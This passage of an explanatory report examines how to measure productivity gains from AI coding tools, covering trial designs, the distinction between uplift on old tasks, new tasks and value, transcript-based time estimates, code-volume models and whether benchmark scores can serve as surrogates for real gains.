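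### Paying more for a shorter trial

METR's first proposed remedy is a short, intensive trial, possibly with higher pay. More people might agree to work without AI for a week than for several months, and researchers could supervise them more closely. A short trial is also less likely to overlap with an update to the AI model. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run trials of AI's effect on human performance. To deal with control groups secretly using AI, they suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and an amnesty at the end for people to admit using it.

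The cost is manageable for now. If tasks average two hours, as they did in the first trial, 800 of them cost $240,000 at $150 an hour, compared with $80,000 at $50. But the pay developers require to work without AI will probably rise as the tools improve.

Money also wouldn't fully solve the problem of withheld tasks, because a developer could save the jobs best suited to AI until the week was over. Researchers could prevent some of this by choosing from issues that were open before they announced the trial. A week is also too short for large projects or for developers to get used to working without AI again. One participant in METR's second trial compared working without it to crossing a city on foot when you are used to taking an Uber. If developers are out of practice, the trial will overstate how much slower they would be if they had never had AI.

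### Giving everyone the same task

In a fixed-task trial, the researchers choose the work, so developers can't withhold the jobs that suit AI best. Everyone attempts the same task, which also makes it easier to compare quality and see who gave up. The main drawback is that a set task can't show how AI affects maintainers working on code they know well. Developers can still refuse to join, or quit when they learn they have to work without AI.

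*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a study design in which nobody has to work without AI. Researchers would estimate how long each task would take by hand, then time people doing it with the latest agent. The post's example is a basic JavaScript interpreter, estimated at 80 hours of unassisted work. Testing a new model on 50 tasks that each take an hour with AI would cost about $10,000, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as AI research.

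Estimating how long a task would take without AI means no developer has to work without it, but the comparison is no longer measured. If the interpreter would have taken 40 hours by hand, half the estimate, then the estimated speedup is twice the true one. Using the same estimates for every model would still show whether newer models make people faster, provided people weren't just getting better at using AI.

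METR has since run a study with a fixed task, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), in which it randomly assigned each participant one of two AI models. Both groups used AI, so the result doesn't show how either model compares with no AI. METR's list of research notes up to that date includes no new trial with a no-AI group.

### Randomising developers instead of tasks

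METR's third option is to have each developer use AI for all of their tasks or for none. Developers would no longer have a reason to withhold particular tasks, because they would know in advance whether they could use AI on them. Those with AI could run as many agents as they liked, and researchers could measure a whole week's work without dividing each hour between tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing the unit of randomisation to suit how effects spread, and the sensible unit for a developer running four agents is the person.

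However, asking developers to give up AI completely demands much more of them than asking them to do without it on half of their tasks. More people would refuse to join, and those assigned to the no-AI group would be more likely to quit or cheat. The trial would also lose precision. If the standard deviation of output between developers is half the mean, a trial with 57 people could reliably detect only effects of about 37% or more. Records of each person's past output would help, but METR would probably still need hundreds of developers.

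Some medical trials randomise the patients who accept randomisation, let the others choose their treatment, and follow both groups. *Partially randomised patient preference trials as an alternative design* (Wasmann, Wijsman and colleagues, 2019) reviews such trials. A coding trial could similarly record the work of developers who insist on using AI. That would show how many there are and how their work differs from that of the randomised developers, but not what they would have done without AI.

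### Staggered rollouts

A company introducing a new tool can often run an experiment without asking for volunteers, because it rarely gives the tool to everybody on the same day. It could draw lots to decide which teams get the tool first, then compare them with those still waiting. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called such rollouts an underused and fairly cheap source of evidence. Nobody has to give up a tool they already have, and everyone continues their normal work, including the jobs that METR's volunteers withheld.

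The order in which teams get the tool has to be random, or at least unrelated to how much they expect to gain. The 718 firms that Chen and Stratton studied adopted AI tools at different times, but the timing was not randomised. The comparison also ends once everyone has the tool, which sometimes took only weeks in the trials of GitHub Copilot. And a team that knows it will get an agent next month may put off the work best suited to the agent. That would lower the waiting teams' output and make the agent look more useful than it is.

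At a company where people already use AI, the rollout of a new AI tool can be used to estimate only what that tool adds to the old ones. If three successive tools each raised output by 20%, the combined gain would be 73%, but only if each gain still held for the people and tasks that came later. Errors in the estimates would compound too. If each tool's true gain were 10% rather than 20%, the combined gain would be 33% rather than 73%.

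## Time saved on tasks versus value produced

Even a perfect trial of how much time AI saves would not show that time saved on tasks becomes value produced, the fourth premise in the argument from benchmark scores to productivity. People change what they do once AI makes some tasks faster. An engineer who can write a pull request in half the time may write more of them, or start a project that previously wasn't worth the effort. The measured saving then depends on whether the researcher times the tasks from a working day before AI or from a working day with it.

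*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) distinguishes old tasks from new tasks. Old tasks are what a person would do in a typical day if AI were not available. New tasks are what the same person does knowing that AI is an option, including tasks that don't use it.

uplift on old tasks = hours the old tasks take without AI ÷ hours they take with AI

uplift on new tasks = hours the new tasks would take without AI ÷ hours they take with AI

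uplift in value = value of a day's work with AI ÷ value of a day's work without AI

Under certain assumptions, uplift in value is at least as large as uplift on old tasks and no larger than uplift on new tasks. Many of the biggest speedups reported for coding agents are estimates of uplift on new tasks, so they are upper bounds on the uplift in value.

### Documents and pull requests

In an example from METR, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

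The same engineer using the same tool can have an uplift of 33% or 50%, depending on which day's tasks are measured. The tasks from a workday before the engineer used AI would take six hours with it instead of eight, an uplift of 8/6, or 33%. The tasks from a workday with AI would take 12 hours without it instead of eight, an uplift of 12/8, or 50%.

Finding the uplift in value requires a rule for what a mix of documents and pull requests is worth. METR uses

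value = √(documents × pull requests)

so a pile of one is worth little without the other. The old day is worth √(4 × 4) = 4 and the new day √(4 × 8) = 5.66, which is 41% more.

The three figures differ more when AI causes a larger change in how long tasks take relative to each other. Suppose a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, and everything else stays the same.

| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
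| --- | --- | --- |
| Day without AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| Day with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

### Why value lies in between

Statisticians who measure inflation have the same problem. If beef becomes cheaper, people buy more of it. Pricing last year's shopping basket understates their gain, because it ignores the switch to beef. Pricing this year's basket overstates the gain, because people would not have bought so much beef at the old prices. The two methods are called the Laspeyres and Paasche indices, and a result dating from Konüs in 1924 shows that the true change in the cost of living lies between them. In Cunningham and Whitfill's model, the price of a task is the time it takes, which AI reduces.

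If AI cuts the work in an engineer's eight-hour day to six hours, the engineer could do 8/6 as much of each task in eight hours, or 33% more. If value grows in proportion to output, that produces 33% more value. An engineer who chooses a different mix of tasks must think it at least as valuable, so the gain is at least 33%.

Reversing the argument shows that the gain in value is at most 50%. Without AI, the new day's work would take 12 hours, so the engineer could have done two thirds of it in eight hours, for two thirds of its value. The engineer chose a different mix of tasks before AI, so the old day must have been worth at least two thirds as much as the new one. The new day is therefore worth at most 3/2 of the old one.

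### When the order fails

The argument assumes that working time is fixed, that value grows in proportion to output, and that people know how long each task takes and choose the best mix of tasks.

According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord criticised the METR economists' assumptions about utility functions, which assign a value to each mix of tasks. The economists acknowledged simplifying but replied that their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions.

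The reply is right if value means hours. If output has to quadruple before value doubles, perhaps because the best ideas come first, the engineer's 41% gain shrinks to 19%, which is below the uplift on old tasks. Another measure is how many times as many hours the engineer would need without AI to do equally valuable work. This ratio is at least the uplift on old tasks for work as valuable as the old day's, and at most the uplift on new tasks for work as valuable as the new day's. Both limits hold even if value doesn't grow in proportion to output, though the two ratios may then differ. Cunningham and Whitfill also derive a version in hours saved, for a person who can take spare time as leisure. This kind of criticism therefore matters most to someone who wants to use an uplift to forecast papers or revenue.

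The assumption that people choose well looks weaker. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial thought AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. Suppose that AI raises the time a pull request takes from one hour to two, but the engineer shifts to two documents and three pull requests a day because they enjoy using AI or believe it is fast. By METR's square-root rule, uplift is then −33% on old tasks, −38% on new tasks and −39% in value, which reverses the order of the three.

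METR gives other reasons why the time saved on tasks might differ from the value produced. People may use a tool now to be good at it next year, and employers find it hard to reward the most productive use of time. Dividing a day into tasks is also partly arbitrary.

### Cadillac tasks

Uplift on new tasks most overstates the value gained when people take on work only because AI has made it quick. METR calls such jobs "Cadillac tasks", a name taken from *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), which compares AI to an offer of a Cadillac for the price of a Toyota. The buyer saves a lot of money compared with the Cadillac's old price, but gains only the difference in value between the Cadillac and the Toyota they would have bought anyway.

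Cunningham also imagines an invention that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. A household that used to buy no gold gains nothing if the gain is measured using its old basket of purchases. If it now spends 1% of its income on things made of gold, buying them at the old price would take as much as its entire income, so its income has doubled when measured using the new basket. Since the gold mostly replaces steel and bronze that worked well enough, the real gain is probably small.

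Whitfill, for example, began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Earlier tools, such as Cursor and Claude Opus 4, had already made apps quicker to build, but not by enough for Whitfill to start. With invented numbers, an app might take 200 hours by hand, 20 with the earlier tools and one with the new model. Uplift on new tasks counts the app as 200 hours of work. But someone who didn't build it when it took 20 hours, and does now, must think it worth at least one hour of their time and less than 20. Seeing when people take up a task as it gets quicker therefore gives a much tighter limit on its value than asking how long it would take by hand.

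Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that these tasks are common, and suggest that they partly explain why workers feel two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest. Windfall Trust finds this explanation more compelling than measurement error or slow adoption. It is also consistent with METR (2026), whose survey respondents reported a larger gain in speed than in value. But nobody has measured how much of the economy's AI-assisted work consists of such tasks, so any estimate of how much they explain is a guess.

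The same speedup can therefore imply very different gains. Suppose AI makes somebody five times as fast at tasks that take up 10% of their time. Cunningham calculates the gain in output for several elasticities of substitution between those tasks and the rest of the work. The gain also depends on whether the 10% is the share of time before using AI or while using it.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if the tasks took 10% of time before AI | Gain if the tasks take 10% of time with AI |
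| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (one kind cannot replace the other) | 8.7% | 40% |
| 1 (shares of time stay the same) | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 (one kind easily replaces the other) | 40% | 8.7% |

When workers can easily substitute one task for another, a task that takes 10% of the day with AI probably took much less before, so speeding it up was worth little. Cunningham guesses that most AI-assisted work is like this. AI lets Cunningham do 16 hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day, but this is mostly fact-checking, literature reviews and charts that would not otherwise get done.

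### What a trial with a fixed list of tasks measures

A trial that fixes its list of tasks before randomising them estimates uplift (time without AI divided by time with AI) on those tasks. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers who mostly weren't yet relying on AI listed real issues from mature projects, so the tasks were close to those they would have done without it. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, which is an uplift of 1/1.19, or about 0.84.

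The trial gives no dependable floor on the uplift in value. The floor would be 0.84 if people chose well, but the slowdown is evidence that they didn't. A developer who knew that AI was slowing them down could have stopped using it, which would have kept the uplift from falling much below 1.

By the time of METR's second trial, developers were choosing their tasks with agents in mind, and Becker and colleagues reported that some withheld the jobs they least wanted to do by hand. One developer withheld a 20-hour issue. If the project needed that work, leaving it out hides a real time saving. But if nobody would have spent 20 hours on it, leaving it out brings the estimate closer to the speedup on tasks developers were already doing before they had agents, which is also worth measuring. Readers can't tell from the recorded times which case applies.

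Cunningham suggests that developers could list all their possible tasks and mark which ones they would do with AI and which without it. Researchers could also attach a nuisance to each task, such as five minutes of online puzzles, and see which tasks people drop first, since those were barely worth doing.

### Time savings in METR's transcripts

Transcripts record work that people chose to do with AI, so estimates based on them measure uplift only on new tasks for which someone used AI.

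METR's study of Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff estimated time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times, allowing for day-to-day variation. The central estimates for each person range from 2.1 to 11.6 times.

METR instructed the AI judge, GPT-5, to give no credit for work that the user had rejected or abandoned, for setting up agents, or for fixing trivial bugs that an agent had introduced. METR checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members supplied 26 of these for their own transcripts, and one person made the other eight from the finished pull requests and issues alone. The judge's estimates and the human ones had a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, so they largely agreed about which jobs were long. The judge's estimates were typically off by a factor of up to two or three, which is accurate enough to distinguish a twofold saving from a twentyfold one,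 but not a threefold saving from a fivefold one.

METR calls the results a soft upper bound on each person's productivity gain, partly because some of the work was of low value. Of the eight pull requests that one person assessed, three and a half were work that the staff member wouldn't have done without AI, and they made up about 47% of the estimated time by hand. If they were worth nothing, only about half of those hours would count. The most extreme transcript had an estimated speedup of 196 times. The user had typed two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 tools for building knowledge graphs. The judge estimated that this would take 13 hours by hand, but few people would have tested all 23.

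The judge's time estimates are also probably too high. They were based on a generic experienced engineer, while staff usually work on what they know best. The judge assessed each transcript separately, so it could count the same job twice if a later session undid the work and someone had to start again.

METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings, where AI doesn't help. Without AI, that work would take 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so the uplift on new tasks is 20/8 = 2.5. If the researcher also spent half the day coding before AI, the uplift on old tasks is 8/(1 + 4) = 1.6, and METR's square-root rule gives an uplift in value of 2.

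The coding figure is a soft upper bound on a person's total gain from AI, because someone could get even more help with writing or analysis outside Claude Code. METR thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

The person with the highest figure, 11.6, averaged 2.3 main agents running at once and used Claude Code for about 11 hours on each active day. The other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.5 agents, with figures between 2.1 and 6.3. Running agents in parallel may well save a lot of time, but with seven people it is hard to separate that effect from differences between the people and their work. The fourth or fifth job started in parallel is also likely to be less valuable than the first.

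### Anthropic's conversations and OpenAI's pull requests

In 2025 Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations from its chat service and estimate how long each task took with AI and would have taken without it. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI cut the time by about 80%.

Anthropic tested Claude's estimates of task length on 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects with tracked completion times. Claude saw only each task's title and description, but the correlation between its ranking of the tasks and the ranking by actual time was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. It overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. The test did not measure the time people spend on tasks with AI. Anthropic acknowledges a large gap in its data on that time, because a conversation doesn't record what the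 user does after closing it. For example, if AI cuts a 90-minute task to 18 minutes, the saving is 80%, but it falls to 50% if the user spends another 27 minutes checking and rewriting the answer.

Anthropic then scaled up its estimates to the US economy. METR summarises the calculation as the share of work for which people regularly use Claude, about 11%, multiplied by the logarithm of the speedup:

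0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.18

Anthropic assumes that it will take ten years for everyone to adopt AI, so this comes to about 1.8% a year. The method, known as Hulten's theorem, is accurate for small changes. For a fivefold change, it is accurate only if people keep spending the same share of their time on each kind of task.

METR thinks the result probably overstates the gain in value, although it looks like a lower bound because the 11% describes how people worked before AI. The fivefold speedup comes from the requests people bring to Claude, but the calculation applies it to every task in the same category. For example, preparing memos and reports includes both memos that Claude can draft from a few notes and memos that depend on three phone calls. If people use Claude mainly for the first kind, and write more of them because they are now easy, the average speedup for the whole category is much smaller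 than fivefold.

Windfall Trust is unconvinced by METR's criticism, because chatbots can translate or write a document from start to finish and the categories are already narrow. This answers part of the criticism, but when a chatbot can do an entire translation, people will also use it for translations that nobody would have paid for. METR seems right about the direction of the error, though neither side has measured its size.

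Epoch AI's study of OpenAI's Codex used three AI judges to estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken by hand. The time engineers actually spent is unknown, so the study can't calculate the ratio between the two. The share of days with more than 24 hours of estimated work rose from 2% to 8%, but this may understate the recent change, because the 2% is based on only 101 days of work and the share was about 1% in the second half of 2025.

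The judges ranked the pull requests almost identically, but for a typical pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI had no human times to check the estimates against. METR's 34 comparisons can't fill that gap, because METR's judge read whole transcripts and Epoch AI's judges saw only the finished changes. The trend is more believable than the level, since a judge that consistently overestimates would do so in both years. But the trend could also come from engineers taking on bulkier and less valuable work.

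### Eight times as much code

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to use the amount of code merged to estimate the increase in value produced. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Such counts are easily inflated, but Kwa started by assuming that each new line was as good as an old one.

In Kwa's simplest model, research output Y depends on the amount of code, C, and the amount of everything else, R, such as thinking, running experiments and writing:

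Y = C^β × R^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. In this model they keep the same share of their time for coding. If AI helps with nothing else, R stays the same while C rises by a factor M of 8. The researcher uplift, U, is then

U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

That means AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every researcher do everything 2.8 times as fast.

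β is probably the weakest number in the formula. Kwa chose it as roughly the median of what people found reasonable and acknowledges substantial uncertainty about it. The uplift is 4.3 at β = 0.7 and exactly 2 at β = 1/3.

How easily code can replace other research work matters much less. If more code is of little use without more thinking, researchers will move time from coding to thinking. They must then be coding extremely fast to merge eight times as much code in less time, and the hours they free for other work make up for the low value of the extra code. If code easily replaces other work, they will spend most of the day coding, and a much smaller speedup is enough to produce the extra code.

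| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup in coding | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

This stability is partly luck, because Kwa shows that the elasticity barely affects the uplift when code output rises by a factor close to e², or about 7.4. Raising the elasticity by one changes the uplift by about 2% at a factor of 8, while the same approximation gives about 12% at a factor of 3.

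The table is also based on the assumption that researchers spend their time well. If code and thinking could not replace each other at all, a sensible researcher would never more than double their code output, however fast the agent. Kwa concludes from the eightfold rise that each can at least partly replace the other. Someone sure that thinking is the bottleneck could instead conclude that much of the code is waste.

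Kwa considers several reasons the estimate could be too high. One is that AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than code where mistakes matter more. If low-stakes code were written eight times as fast and high-stakes code only twice as fast, many of the extra lines would be the less valuable kind. Allowing for such a difference lowers the estimated uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7.

AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. Among ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial, tasks with AI allowed produced between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines as tasks without it. Adjusting for this with Kwa's central estimate of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold rise in code per person to 4.4-fold, and the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than about a factor of two, because code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by mid-2026, and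 AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period. The argument is reasonable but not secure because, as Kwa notes, researchers who code fast enough may stop reading what the agent writes, which would leave the extra lines in place.

Some of the code may do something new that hardly matters. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to draw diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. In the model, each extra piece of code is worth less than the one before, which accounts for some of this. The model doesn't account for people who write code because it has become fun.

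On the other hand, the 2.8 figure is based on the assumption that AI speeds up only coding. If AI also made other research work 1.3 times as fast, the figure would be 3.2. Kwa gives a central estimate of about 2.5 and thinks the true value is probably above 2.

Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who worked on both of its developer trials, finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single measure. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing only about 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also has doubts about who counts as a contributor. Anthropic could settle much of this by having people judge the length and usefulness of a random sample of its old and new code.

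Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Kwa's figure of 2.83 for researcher uplift doesn't contradict this, because research also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research grows with researcher uplift to the power of 0.55, so an uplift of 2.83 would speed up research by a factor of only 1.77.

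Later evidence on the pace of research is too imprecise to test Kwa's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. If AI assistance were the whole cause, Greenblatt's formula would imply a researcher uplift of 1.2 to 7 times.

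## Whether benchmark scores can be made to predict productivity gains

Forecasters could skip most trials if they could predict a model's uplift from its benchmark score. The score would then be a surrogate, a quick and cheap measure used in place of the outcome of interest because there is evidence that it predicts that outcome. Medical researchers have used surrogates for decades. Finding out how long cancer patients live can take many years, so a trial may instead record how long they go without a relapse. Statisticians have worked out what evidence would justify such a substitution, and that evidence doesn't yet exist for benchmark scores.

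### Prentice's criterion

Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, trace the formal methods back to the statistician Ross Prentice, who proposed in 1989 that a surrogate should capture all of a treatment's effect on the outcome. For coding tools, Prentice's criterion would be

P(output | score, tool) = P(output | score)

This condition means that once you know a tool's score, knowing which tool it is doesn't help you predict how much developers will get done with it. Coding agents could easily violate this condition. Suppose two agents both score 70%, but one replies in ten seconds and the other in two minutes. If developers get more done with the faster agent, its speed affects their output without affecting its score.

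Even in medicine, a single trial usually has too little data to check the criterion, as *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains. A trial comparing two AI models can't check it at all. The score is the same for everyone using a given model, so the trial can't separate its effect from that of everything else about the model.

### Pooling trials and combining measures

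Medical researchers therefore pool many trials and check how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome across trials. They summarise the fit as a trial-level R², the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate effects account for. A correlation among individual patients isn't enough, since those who go longer without a relapse may also live longer because they were healthier to begin with. Similarly, developers may be quick at the tasks an agent gets right simply because those tasks are easy.

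With enough trials, researchers can also calculate a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would make them confident of some effect on the outcome. If the threshold were 15 points on a coding benchmark, a model that scored 11 points higher than another might still be no more useful.

The economist Susan Athey and co-authors developed the surrogate index for cases where no single early measure can stand in for the final outcome. Researchers use past data to fit a formula that predicts the final outcome from several early measures, then apply it to a new experiment where they have only those measures. An index for coding agents might combine a benchmark score, response time, price and the share of patches that maintainers accept.

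*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. Treatment in the new experiment must be as good as random, given what researchers know about the participants. The early measures must jointly satisfy Prentice's criterion. The relation between the early measures and the outcome must be the same in the past data as in the new experiment. The third assumption is hard to rely on with AI, because a formula learned from students using a chatbot in 2024 may not hold for maintainers supervising agents in 2026.

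The method has worked elsewhere. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares a surrogate index with the revenue a business earned over 18 months. With more than a month of early data, the index gave almost the same estimate of the treatment's effect as the revenue itself. But a surrogate can also get the direction of an effect wrong. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the "surrogate paradox", in which a change to a product increases short-term engagement but makes customers more likely to leave eventually. METR's early-2025 trial may contain an example, since developers seemed to write more code with AI while their tasks took longer.

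### LaLonde's comparison

The economist Robert LaLonde found a direct way to test an estimate made without an experiment, by comparing it with an experiment on the same people. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) describes the experiment he used. In the 1970s, a US programme gave up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects, chosen at random from a larger group. The training raised yearly earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women.

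In 1986 LaLonde replaced the experiment's control group with people from national surveys, as a researcher without an experiment would have to. The men in those surveys had earned $14,000 to $19,000 in 1975, compared with about $3,000 for the men in the programme. LaLonde adjusted for such differences with the standard methods of the time. Many of the resulting estimates were large and negative, and they varied so much between methods that a researcher without the experiment couldn't have known which to trust.

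Methods have improved since, and some later estimates came close to the experimental result for a subset of the men. But Imbens and Xu show that these data generally fail a placebo test, in which researchers estimate the training's effect on earnings from before it began. The true effect is zero, so any other estimate means that the groups still differ. A single match between a non-experimental estimate and an experimental result can therefore be luck.

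The same comparison would work for any quick estimate of AI's effect, including benchmark scores, surveys and estimates from transcripts. METR's early-2025 trial made this comparison for developers' own estimates, which were badly wrong. To do the same for benchmark scores, researchers need scores for several models and the uplift from each model, measured on the same kind of developer.

### Why existing trials cannot be combined

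Suppose three teams each run a sound trial, with a different model and different developers. The numbers here are invented.

| Trial | Benchmark score | Measured time saved | Time saved at a score of 50%, if scores have no effect | Time saved at a score of 50%, if 10 points of score add 5 points of saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students doing short exercises | 30% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
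| Maintainers of an old codebase | 50% | −10% | −10% | −10% |
| Engineers building a new product | 70% | 20% | 20% | 10% |

The last two columns show what each group would have saved with a model scoring 50%, under two opposite assumptions about scores. Both assumptions fit the measured results perfectly. A straight line through the three results gives a third answer, that ten extra points of score reduce the saving by 2.5 points. Testing several models on the same group would add results without adding unknowns, whereas a trial with a fourth kind of developer would add one of each.

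The web-server experiment, the company trials of GitHub Copilot and METR's trials differ in their developers, tasks and outcome measures as well as in their tools, so differences in their results can't be attributed to the tools alone. The August 2026 review *Vibe Coding* found no study that compared generations of models while holding developers' experience and task complexity constant.

### Experiments that varied the model

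The closest software study to such an experiment is old and used short exercises. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had 243 people, about 80% of them students, write code either without AI or with one of seven models, which offered either autocomplete or a chat window. Participants had 35 minutes to complete as many tasks as they could, and each task took about six minutes.

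In an experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, people without AI averaged 400 seconds per task. GPT-3.5 saved 78 seconds and the weaker CodeLlama-34b saved 64, though only the GPT-3.5 result was statistically significant. CodeLlama-7b, the weakest model, saved no time. Higher-scoring models tended to help more, but not in proportion to their scores. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than that of CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster. GPT-4o did no better than GPT-3.5, although the researchers added it later, outside the random assignment.

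Beyond a certain point, higher benchmark scores may stop bringing practical benefits, but with about 30 people per group, the data don't rule out a proportional relation. The 95% intervals for the two speed gains run from 2.8% to 38.7% and from −11.2% to 24.6%. For each 1% of benchmark improvement, the first gain could be as small as 0.15% and the second as large as 0.29%, so the same rate could fit both.

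The results by type of task are another reason for caution about predicting productivity gains from benchmark scores. AI seemed to cut the time for data-handling tasks by 26.3%, but to add 11.4% to the time for algorithmic problems, which came from the HumanEval benchmark itself. Acceptance rates were no better than benchmark scores as a guide to time saved. Users accepted 5% of CodeLlama-34b's autocomplete suggestions and 9% of CodeLlama-7b's, although CodeLlama-34b saved them more time.

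In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), the Yale economist Ali Merali tested more models, but on translators rather than software developers. Merali randomly assigned 300 translators to use no AI or one of 13 models, the strongest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model cut the time per task by 12.3%. The reduction was 21.1% for slower translators and 4.9% for faster ones, so even within one profession the time saved by extra computing power depends on who is using the model.

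*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), a second paper with the same main title, covers more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Its main result is that each year of model progress cut task time by 8%. But Merali counted people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so the 8% partly reflects the benefit of having any AI. Among AI users alone, task time fell by about 6% for each tenfold increase in computing power, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

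To measure quality, Merali had graders mark analytical work on a seven-point scale. Models working alone scored about half a point higher with each tenfold increase in computing power, and the best scored above 6. People working with a model averaged about 4.3, however strong the model was, because they improved weak models' drafts but made strong models' drafts worse. A forecast of the quality of assisted work based on the models' solo grades would have shown a steady rise that didn't happen. The participants used simple chatbots with few tools, so the result may not apply to coding agents.

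### When developers lost their best model

On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 was released, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro compared with Fable 5's 80.0%. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared the public pull requests of 297 Fable 5 users with those of 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

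When Fable 5 was available, the share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also followed 1,208 developers through five ordinary model upgrades. After these upgrades, the share fell by 0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2), and the number of pull requests merged per week rose by 2.4% relative to developers who didn't switch (−4.9% to +10.2%).

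The merge rate is weak evidence because it had almost no room to rise, as developers already got 94.5% of their pull requests merged within a week before the upgrades. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own authors, so a merge mostly shows that the author was satisfied. A model that halved the time each change took could leave the merge rate unchanged.

The weekly count has no ceiling, and it is evidence against a literal reading of the scores. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and using an agent adds 15 minutes of overhead. If the agent succeeds 69% of the time, the expected time is about 34 minutes. At 80% it is 27 minutes, so the developer finishes about 24% more tasks, well above the top of Hua's interval. Hua's explanation is that developers mostly delegate tasks the older model could already do. If both models succeed on nearly all of those, the better model's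 lead on harder tasks makes little difference until developers delegate harder work. Hua looked only at the week after each upgrade, which may be too soon to see that change. Developers could also have spent any time they saved on something other than pull requests.

### Comparing models without a no-AI group

Many developers now refuse to work without AI, but a trial can avoid asking them to by randomly assigning one of several models to each person or task. It then measures how much better one model is than another:

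uplift from new model = uplift from old model × (time with old model ÷ time with new model)

If a task takes 60 minutes with the old model and 50 with the new one, the new model's uplift is 1.2 times the old one's. That is enough to test whether higher scores go with larger gains, but a trial that compares only the two models doesn't show how either compares with working without AI. If the old model's uplift was 0.84, as in METR's early-2025 trial, the new one only brings developers back to about their speed without AI. If it was 2, the new one raises it to 2.4. Such a trial also doesn't measure any delay that all the models share, such as the time it takes to understand code that somebody else wrote.

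Testing a wider range of models makes it easier to see a relation between benchmark scores and productivity gains. But developers used to the best agent may resent being given one from two years ago, so some of the refusals would return.

### Measures closer to real work

Most coding scores that AI companies publish are still pass rates. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examines nine benchmarks used in the reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Of the eight with enough documentation, seven were scored by the share of tasks passed, and six had no explicit statement of what ability they were meant to measure. Berndt and colleagues call for evidence that the scores predict related outcomes.

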